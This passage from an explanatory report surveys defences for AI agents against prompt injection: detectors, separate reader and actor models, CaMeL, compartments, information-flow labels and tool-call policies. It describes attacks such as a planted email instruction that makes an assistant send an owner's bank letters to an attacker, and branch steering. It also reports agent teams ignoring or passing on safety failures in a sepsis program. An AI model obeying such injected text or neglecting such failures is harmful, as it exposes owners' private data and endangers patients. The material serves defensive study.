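The attackers behind these percentages had large computing resources and could keep revising their text, sometimes guided by the detector's own confidence score, so the figures don't mean that nine in ten attack emails get through. Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed.

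Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a low score from a fixed set of attacks. The Sanitizer and the fixed format weren't among the 12. The Sanitizer's 30% may well be too low, since its attacker had only ten rounds of revision. The fixed format should hold up better because ordinary code enforces it, but the 864 attacks came from a general benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies the format for gaps.

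Nasr and colleagues argue that training can make a model meaningfully robust only if the attacks keep improving during training. The later IH-Challenge work, which Nasr co-wrote, trained GPT-5 Mini this way. People who adapted their attacks still succeeded against the trained model about 12% of the time.

### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". A filter that misses 5% of attacks is likely to let one through if the attacker keeps trying, and an attacker with a copy of the filter could test emails against it first and send only one that passes.

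The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, one of its technical directors. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases that programmers now know how to prevent, and sees a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Marking text and training models can make attacks harder, but David C warns buyers against any product whose maker claims it can "stop" them. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

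OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also compares injection to scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI is more optimistic about reducing the harm. It trains an automated attacker to find new injections against its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. By March 2026, it reported that most known attempts to steal data through ChatGPT failed because the model refused.

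That report is encouraging, but it leaves out any attack that OpenAI never noticed. OpenAI also describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing. Better evidence for filters comes from the stress test of Claude Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic's detectors helped a model that already resisted many attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

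Much of the disagreement is therefore about which attacker to plan for. A filter that stops most copies of a mass email prevents many thefts, even if someone determined to rob one particular owner may get past it with more time. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts in the filter's logs can reveal them early. If a detector flags ten emails from one sender in a night, the harness could pause the mail assistant until its owner wakes up.

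A filter that doesn't disrupt ordinary mail is worth using, but the owner should set the assistant's permissions assuming that some attacks will get past it. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's delivery notice would have no access to letters from the bank.

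## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

An assistant that handles a delivery notice with only a stranger's privileges can't steal the bank's letters, but it can't do much for its owner either. One option is to split the assistant into a model that reads what strangers send but has no tools, and a second model that has the tools but never reads those messages. The system's structure enforces this separation, called isolation, however the models behave. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey the field and argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often share a cause, the loss of a boundary between parts of the system.

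### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design with three parts. A privileged model takes the owner's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary program code, sits between them. It stores untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.

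For the mail assistant's hourly summary, this works as follows:

1. The controller passes the owner's request to the privileged model, which asks for the unread mail.
2. The controller fetches the mail, stores it as $VAR1 and reports that it has done so.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the actual emails to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
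4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the owner.

The delivery notice with the planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model. That model may well follow the instruction, but it can't search the mailbox or send anything, so it can't leak the bank's letters, however persuasive the notice is. The summary is still untrusted text, so Willison rules out links and images that could carry private data to an outside site.

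Willison lets the quarantined model pass one kind of output directly to the privileged model, a choice from a fixed list that the controller can check. For example, the quarantined model might sort each email into "school", "bank", "delivery" or "other". An instruction planted in an email could make it choose the wrong category, but the instruction's text couldn't reach the privileged model this way.

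Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats everything the owner types as trustworthy, which fails when the owner pastes in a stranger's email. An attacker could still use a summary to persuade the owner to copy private data to a website by hand.

### CaMeL

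The pattern has another gap. The quarantined model can't choose the actions, but it can supply the details that go into them. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 when they published CaMeL, a more elaborate system. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the gap and how CaMeL fixes it.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the school the document that the school requested in its latest email. The privileged model needs the document's name and the school's address, which are both in the email. If a stranger has sent an email that looks like the school's, the quarantined model may return the stranger's address. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the owner wanted but sends the document to the stranger.

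CaMeL begins by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It does so from the owner's request alone, before the system has opened any email. Simplified, the plan for the school's document might look like this:

```
email    = get_latest_email("school")
name     = ask_reader("Which document do they want?", email)
address  = ask_reader("Where should it go?", email)
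document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary code, then runs the program. It calls the quarantined model when it reaches the second and third lines. Nothing in the email can add lines to the program or reorder them.

The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its tags, so `address` counts as untrusted because `email` does.

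Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a set of policies. A policy for `send_email` might allow the call only if the owner already trusts the recipient's address. The stranger's address isn't trusted, so the interpreter stops and asks the owner. A second policy could cover the attachment. If the fake email asks for a letter from the bank, and that letter is tagged as readable only by the owner, the interpreter can refuse to send it even to the school's real address.

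CaMeL would stop the original theft even without the tags, because the plan for an hourly summary doesn't include searching for bank letters or emailing outsiders. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), gives an idea of how often planning in advance is enough. It sorts the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the owner's task would never include. In the other 47, as with the request from the school, the plan already contains the steps an attacker would want.

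Separating the models also improves privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the model that reads the mail can be a small one on the owner's own machine. The company that runs the larger planning model then never receives the mail.

### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. Losing seven points of useful work for this protection seems reasonable compared with the detector that halved it on the same benchmark.

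The drop in completed tasks can be much larger, though. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two other models, it completed only 37.5% of them with its policies on, about half the share it completed with them off. The policies blocked every attack but also made many ordinary tasks impossible. They were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own, so they had some stake in this result, but they cite a similar drop in a third system, from 15 to 8 of 21 workplace chat tasks.

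Turning the policies off to recover the lost work is unsafe. One banking task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. This let the untrusted file control which tools were called, and the attack succeeded.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with the fatigue of owners who must keep approving actions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

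CaMeL also has side channels, ways for information to escape through the system's behaviour instead of through the data it sends. Its designers demonstrated two, one using indirect dependencies between values and the other using errors that an attacker triggers on purpose. An indirect dependency can leak information if, for example, a plan opens a clinic's website only when an email confirms an appointment. The request may contain nothing private, but whoever runs the site can infer the appointment from the visit.

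Garby and colleagues found a related leak in the tags. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the owner's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change doesn't run, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret. The program may then send the variable to anyone, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A second leak comes from the code that restarts a plan after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

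These leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection because the plan has to contain a suitable structure, and a stranger can't write the plan by sending an email. They matter more for confidential records than for a list of school trips.

### A compartment for each application

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) divides the assistant by application rather than by task. Each app gets a compartment with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the owner's request, selects the app to handle it and passes along the data that app needs. A request from one app to another must go through the hub in a set format, and the owner has to approve it unless they have already permitted that kind of exchange.

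Wu and colleagues tested this with an email app and a cloud drive. A malicious email contained instructions to take sensitive documents from the drive, send them out and delete the evidence. The attack worked without compartments, but with them the email app's model had to request access to the drive through the hub, and the owner saw the request.

On a larger set of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against a comparable system without compartments. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, always with a warning attached. Whether those attacks succeed depends on whether the owner clicks "allow", so neither 7.6% nor zero is IsolateGPT's attack success rate.

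Compartments also prevent harm when there is no attacker. In another test, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The assistant without compartments passed the medical details to the travel app, which had requested "personal" information. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before sharing the data. The user refused and then had to enter the ordinary booking details by hand.

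IsolateGPT handled ordinary requests as well as the comparison system did, and took less than 30% longer on about three quarters of them. But it would do little to contain the theft of the bank's letters. The delivery notice and the letters are in the same mailbox, so the whole attack takes place inside the email app, and Wu and colleagues explicitly leave attacks within one app out of scope. The remaining protection is that IsolateGPT asks for the owner's approval before any action that can't be undone, such as sending an email, so a request made at 3 a.m. would at least wait until the owner woke up.

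### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

An owner can try the basic idea without a new interpreter. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) describes a version built from two ordinary OpenClaw agents. The reader opens the email and can only store a summary of it. The actor can send email but receives only that summary. In the full version, the summary is in JSON, a standard format, with named fields for the sender, subject, main content and action items.

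Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They ran 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then tested three defences on those 649.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
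| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent with JSON summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor with JSON summaries | 0 | 0% |

Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had beaten the single agent, which affects how to read every row. The 100% therefore doesn't measure how vulnerable OpenClaw is. An attack that the model resists 97% of the time might have been included because it happened to succeed once, and it would probably fail on a second try even with no defence.

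Luck can't explain the whole drop in successful attacks. Even if all 22,899 attacks had been equally likely to succeed, each would have had a 2.83% chance, and about 18 of the 649 that succeeded would be expected to succeed again. With separate agents, only two did. None did when the agents also used the JSON format, but the difference between two and none is too small to show that the format helped.

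Cheng and Tsao also didn't run the other 22,250 attacks against the separated agents. Some attacks that fail against one agent might work better against two, for instance if they read like a harmless action item. Cheng and Tsao's estimates for the full set, such as 0.009% for the separated agents, assume that none would. Even for attacks like the 649, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5% despite a result of zero.

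In the full version, 63.7% of the injections still left some trace in the reader's summary. The main content field accepts free text, unlike the fixed lists in Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewall. A program checked the summaries for email addresses and typical injection phrases, but it only counted matches and didn't block any summaries. The actor apparently didn't act on what remained because it arrived without the surrounding persuasion. An attacker who knew about the two agents could write text meant to survive the summary, but Cheng and Tsao didn't test that. They also report only attack rates, so it isn't clear how much useful work the two agents could still do.

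An owner who copies this design should check what else the two agents share. If they run on one gateway with OpenClaw's default settings, the actor can open the reader's transcript, which includes the original email. A shared memory file would create the same problem.

### False data from the reader

All these designs limit what a planted instruction can make the system do, but the model that reads can still give false answers. A wrong account number on an invoice can get past them, as it can get past the Sanitizer. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL does not try to stop misleading text, such as a false summary, from reaching the owner.

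This problem is worse when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), adapts CaMeL to such agents in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, such as "if there is a cookie notice, click to close it". The reader looks at the screen and reports whether the notice is there and where to click.

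An attacker can exploit this by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The reading model classifies the advertisement as a cookie notice, the plan follows the branch for cookie notices, and the click opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the reading model's answer against the page's underlying code and against a second model, but their attacks got past both checks.

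In October, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, by Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), tested branch steering in 74 cases. The attacks succeeded in 90.5% of cases against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, so separating planning from reading gave almost no protection against attacks designed for this weakness.

That figure doesn't apply to the original CaMeL, which includes policies. CaMeL-NOVA leaves them out because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. It might open a preview or confirm a payment. Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, instead gives each branch a list of permitted sites, tools and values before the agent sees the screen. Ordinary code then compares every outgoing web request and tool call with that list. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in their full benchmark and kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on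 harmless tasks.

Zingrillo and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, so an outside attacker may do better. COBRA also can't check anything that never appears in a request, such as a price shown only on the screen. When it needs a value that no trusted source can supply, it is supposed to ask. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases, including a request to send an order to the customer's saved address. Asking is sensible, but an owner might reasonably expect the assistant to look the address up.

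### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL works best when the owner's request determines the steps, as in "summarise my new mail". It works less well for "deal with whatever the school needs", because the assistant can't know what to do until it has read the email. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence. The usual solution is to ask the owner to approve the action, which brings back the fatigue of constant approvals.

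*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of such open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions in outside text. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on older tests struggled on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero there with every model, but completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own runs on those tasks because CaMeL needs so many task-specific policies.

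Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that most computer tasks are predictable enough to plan in advance if the planner prepares for what might go wrong. This makes the plans longer. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans average 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while CaMeL-NOVA's average 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks the agent never uses. The agent still uses only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one, because the planner runs once. A version based on FIDES, a label system that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

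CaMeL-NOVA reportedly keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts, and 28% with one attempt. These figures are for 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the split. Five attempts is a generous allowance for an assistant that sends real email, because its owner can't take back emails sent in earlier attempts.

So far, even better models complete fewer tasks when the roles are separated. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, also with up to five attempts, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 39% when it filled both roles in COBRA. However, a strong planner can help a weak reader. UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 24% of the tasks alone and 37% with GPT-5 writing the plans.

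A reasonable compromise for the mail assistant is to use a fixed plan for routine jobs, such as the hourly summary, and to handle open-ended requests only when the owner is there to approve the steps.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing work among agents can also weaken safety when nobody is attacking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

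With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour in another kind of team.

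Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem or pass it on. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender task, the link was clear only for Opus 4.7.

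The 84% may be somewhat too high. Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged whether the agents had tested, found and fixed problems, and it had information about how each run turned out. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it may still have been biased towards finding negligence in the runs that ended badly.

More communication didn't reliably help. Group chats worked for some models, but having agents review each other's work mostly failed, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it.

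A safety lead is hard to combine with isolation because it needs to see everything and be able to intervene anywhere. The dual-model pattern is meant to avoid having an agent that reads strangers' text and can change anything. The planner is a better candidate for the role because it has the owner's whole request and reads no untrusted text. But it can't see the result of the task, so a person or a separate check would have to review it.

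It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a reader and an actor, because Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, in larger teams that were building software or writing consulting proposals. But a warning can also get lost between two agents. A reader could leave its suspicions out of a summary that has no place for them, much as Walsh's agent left them out of its notes. Adding a yes-or-no field for "this looks like an attack" would require the reader to report any suspicion, and the controller could check the field and stop before the actor starts. The field wouldn't help against an email that the reader fails to recognize as an attack.

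## Tracking where data came from and checking every action

Even when a model fails to recognise an attack, ordinary program code can record that a piece of text came from a stranger. Information-flow control, a method dating from the 1970s, relies on such records. The system labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, keeps the labels when data are combined, and blocks certain actions based on the labels. CaMeL's tags are one version of this method.

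### Two labels and two checks

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the method for agents. Every piece of data has an integrity label, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a secrecy label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. When the system mixes data x and y, the result z gets these labels:

integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, otherwise U

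readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When data from different sources is mixed, one untrusted sentence makes the whole mixture untrusted, and a person is allowed to read the mixture only if they are allowed to read everything in it. Since it is hard to tell which parts of the context window influenced a model's answer, the simplest systems give the answer the combined label of the whole window.

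Before an action, program code runs one or both of these checks:

- **Trusted action:** the context in which the model chose the action has integrity T, and so do any details that matter, such as the recipient of a payment.
- **Permitted flow:** recipients ⊆ readers(data to be sent).

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, require a trusted context for actions with lasting consequences, such as deleting a file. They allow an agent to send data if the request comes from a trusted context or if the recipients are already allowed to read the data. The owner can therefore send a private file to someone new. Untrusted text can at most cause data to go to people who were already allowed to read it.

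The theft of the bank's letters shows how this works. Costa and colleagues count an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and the table uses the same rule. The table is based on the assumption that a message from the school arrived with the delivery notice.

| Step | Context: integrity | Context: readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hourly task sends the owner's request | T | Anyone | The turn starts |
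| The harness adds the notice {owner, attacker} and the school's message {owner, school} | U | Owner | Allowed, since reading changes nothing |
| The model searches for the bank's letters {owner, bank} | U | Owner | Allowed, for the same reason |
| The model asks to email the letters to the attacker | U | Owner | Refused, because both checks fail |
| The model sends its summary to the owner's chat | U | Owner | Allowed, because the owner may read it |

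The code gives the delivery notice the same labels whether it is genuine or malicious, so it doesn't need to detect malice, and better wording doesn't help the attacker.

The same rules also block useful searches. The school's message mentions a museum trip, and the model tries to look up the opening hours on the web. The system refuses because the context is untrusted and the query would go to a search company, which isn't among the permitted readers.

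### Keeping labels from spreading

Once an ordinary agent has read one email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, a problem researchers call label creep. Costa and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark and compared the ordinary agent with their own system, FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
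|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES limits label creep by hiding data. If a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it under a name, much as the dual-model pattern does, and shows the model only the name. Data that wouldn't change the label stay visible. The model can pass the name to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the model can also read the hidden text itself, but doing so makes its context untrusted and prevents many later actions.

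FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks. Hiding data helped little because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leak. GPT-4o also had trouble handling the named values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

No attack succeeded against either agent with the checks on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with the checks off. The score was perfect partly because of how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a type of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if the benchmark ever placed an attack there. This gives a clear test of the checks, but a real owner has no list of where attacks will appear.

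*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces label creep differently. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the step needs. The system combines the labels of only those parts, then blanks out anything with a stricter label than the combined one before the agent's model runs. If the screener wrongly leaves out the delivery notice, the system also hides the notice from the model, so the mistake may keep the agent from doing useful work but doesn't weaken security.

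RTBAS can use either of two screeners, one built from a language model and the other from a small model's attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. It stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell by 10% with the first screener and 7.4% with the second. Team-chat tasks were affected most, with only 22–33% completed, because many of them involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. RTBAS skipped suspicious actions in this test, and asking the user instead would have saved some of those tasks. It also took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as an undefended agent.

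Labels interfere little with tasks that don't depend on untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues tested their agent, Prudentia, on simulated websites where it had to post a comment or upvote a post. It could do both without reading what strangers had written, and no attack succeeded. Tasks such as "read this file and follow its instructions", which are common in AgentDojo's banking tests, depend entirely on untrusted text. FIDES is supposed to refuse most of these.

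### Biba's model and the reference monitor

Narisetty and colleagues trace these systems to earlier work in computer security. In Biba's integrity model of 1977, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can't change anything above that level. The trusted-action check applies this rule to an agent. After reading strangers' mail, the assistant drops to a stranger's level and can't send mail on the owner's authority. It can regain that authority only through endorsement, in which a trusted person deliberately decides to treat the data as trusted.

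A policy monitor, which is ordinary program code outside the model, allows or refuses each proposed action under fixed rules. It corresponds to the reference monitor that Anderson described in 1972, which has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

Personal agents can fail all of these requirements. A monitor that checks only the model's tool calls would miss what an OpenClaw skill's script does on the host machine. The monitor isn't tamperproof if the agent can edit the file that contains its rules. Nobody can verify a language model the way they can verify a short program, so asking a second model to approve actions doesn't meet the standard.

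### Rules on tool calls

A policy monitor can also work without labels. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that checks only the name of the tool and the details of the request. For the hourly summary, its rules might be:

- Allow listing unread mail.
- Allow sending a chat message when the recipient is the owner.

Progent blocks everything else by default. The delivery notice can lead the model to request an outgoing email, but no rule allows one. The model gets an error message with the reason and can continue the summary.

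Since few owners would write such rules for every request, Progent has a language model write them from the owner's request before the agent reads anything from outside. Some tasks need more permissions later. For example, if the owner asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague emailed, nobody knows which tools the assistant needs until it opens the email. The rule-writing model can then propose new rules, but by then text from outside may have influenced it.

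Progent therefore compares the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy P′ allows nothing that P didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise P′ is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions like this one, does the comparison. A stranger might trick the model into proposing a rule that allows mail to the attacker, but the rule can't take effect unnoticed.

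On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as much useful work. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. With only the initial rules and no updates, the attack success rate was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

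The 1.0% figure is impressive, but with automatic approval the solver no longer prevents anything. The protection comes from the rules and from the model's tendency not to propose bad ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead an update to relax the rules. The solver addresses this risk only if someone reviews the expansions.

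A model can also write bad rules without being tricked. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9% with model-written rules, and to zero with rules Shi and colleagues wrote by hand. Most attacks that got past the model's rules used a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told the two tools apart without knowing which to trust.

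Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks a request's details but not where the data in them came from. If its rules let the assistant email the school, they may also let it send the school a letter that came from the bank. A label system would refuse to send the letter unless the owner had asked it to in a trusted context. But Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It can run as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, though the proxy can't check tools built into the agent.

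Neither approach helps much when the attack stays within what the task allows. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, real hotel.

### An adaptive test on a small model

Detectors did well against fixed sets of attacks but did worse when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that policy monitors, too, have mostly been tested against fixed attacks. In June 2026 they tested Progent against an adaptive attack. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to run the agent and write the rules.

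Their adapted text described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They hoped this would persuade the rule-writing model to allow it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Team chat | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
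| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues think its polite wording may have fooled the rule-writing model slightly more often but made the agent less likely to obey. The low figure could therefore mean the attack was weak.

We can't judge Progent by the office tasks, because those attacks failed against the small model even without a defence. Without these tasks, the averages are higher, at 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, but follow the same pattern.

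Progent also made the agent much less useful here. The share of tasks it completed under the standard attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the system called a language model about 15 times as often per task. Some of the drop in successful attacks may have occurred because the agent was doing less overall. Shi and colleagues saw little loss of useful work with GPT-4o, so the small model may have written poor rules.

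Narisetty and colleagues used eight user tasks from each group, left out travel because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops, and tried only one adapted wording. They didn't test an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, or one that does all its damage through permitted actions. They call the result consistent with the idea that a policy monitor is harder to attack than a detector, but not proof of it. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on this principle.

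Shi and colleagues had already tried three adaptive attacks on Progent with automatic approval, including one from an automated attack program, and the attacks succeeded only slightly more often. That is encouraging, but Progent has been tested far less than detectors have.

### Leaks through the agent's decisions

FIDES's labels track data as it moves, but an agent's choices, such as which website it opens, can also leak information. CaMeL has the same limitation. Costa and colleagues chose to accept this risk, arguing that full protection would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

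FIDES also has an optional exception for short answers. If the isolated model answers only yes or no to "Does this email ask for a meeting?", its answer can't contain a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The same exception can release a yes-or-no fact about a secret. One answer reveals little, but 20 can distinguish 2²⁰, or just over a million, possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit code. This risk is remote for the mail assistant because a stranger would need the planner to ask 20 suitable questions. Costa and colleagues didn't use the exception in their tests.

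Garby and colleagues object that someone inspecting a run of FIDES can't tell an intended exception from a leak. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, that labels every value and every decision. While a program is in a branch that depends on the owner's bank balance, whatever it produces counts as secret, and the interpreter stops it from adding a message to a public conversation. To treat untrusted data as trusted, the programmer has to write an "endorse" command, which a reviewer can find in the code.

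They proved that this works for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Imagine two runs that start with different secrets but are otherwise the same. An observer without access to the secrets should see the same outcomes, with the same probabilities. One kind of leak remains, because a secret can affect whether a program finishes at all. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, then

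Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible outcomes. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ is at most 0.03. If both always finish, it is zero.

The proof makes no assumption about how well the model behaves. Garby and colleagues checked it by computer, and the program they verified is the one that runs the agent, so translating the design into code cannot introduce mistakes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policies switched off, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

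This is the strongest guarantee of any system here, but it covers only how labels propagate, not whether the initial labels were correct or an endorsement was wise.

### Who assigns the first label

In an email, the text and subject can come from anyone, but mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address. Costa et al. and Zhong et al. suggest that a system could trust the address and distrust the rest. Somebody has to make such decisions for every tool, and Zhong et al. accept that this will probably burden developers.

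Forgotten labels are particularly dangerous when a system trusts unlabelled data by default. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. RTBAS treats unlabelled text as both trusted and public. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but it would block more work until developers had labelled everything.

A tool can also remove a label by accident. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent sends the user a message containing private data. If another tool later reads the sent messages and returns them as public, the data lose their protection. Memory files cause the same problem when they store text without recording where it came from.

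In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instruction to delete file 13, which may be routine tidying or an attack, depending on who gave it and what the task is. To judge the action, a system has to know which input caused it and where that input came from. They represent this knowledge with idealised functions that always give the right answer, and acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist in practice.

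Pasted text is also a problem, because most of these systems give the label T to whatever the user enters. In Zhong and colleagues' test, RTBAS missed a possible injection because the text containing it was labelled as the user's own. A chat app could label pasted passages as untrusted unless the owner says otherwise. RTBAS can already give parts of one message different labels, but the app would have to mark which parts were pasted.

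### Asking the owner

When a check blocks an action the owner wants, the agent usually asks the owner for approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often different agents would need to ask on AgentDojo. The ordinary agent asks before every action with consequences, while the others ask only when a label check fails. The figures are for o3-mini, and each approval count is a total over all the tasks that agent completed.

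| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

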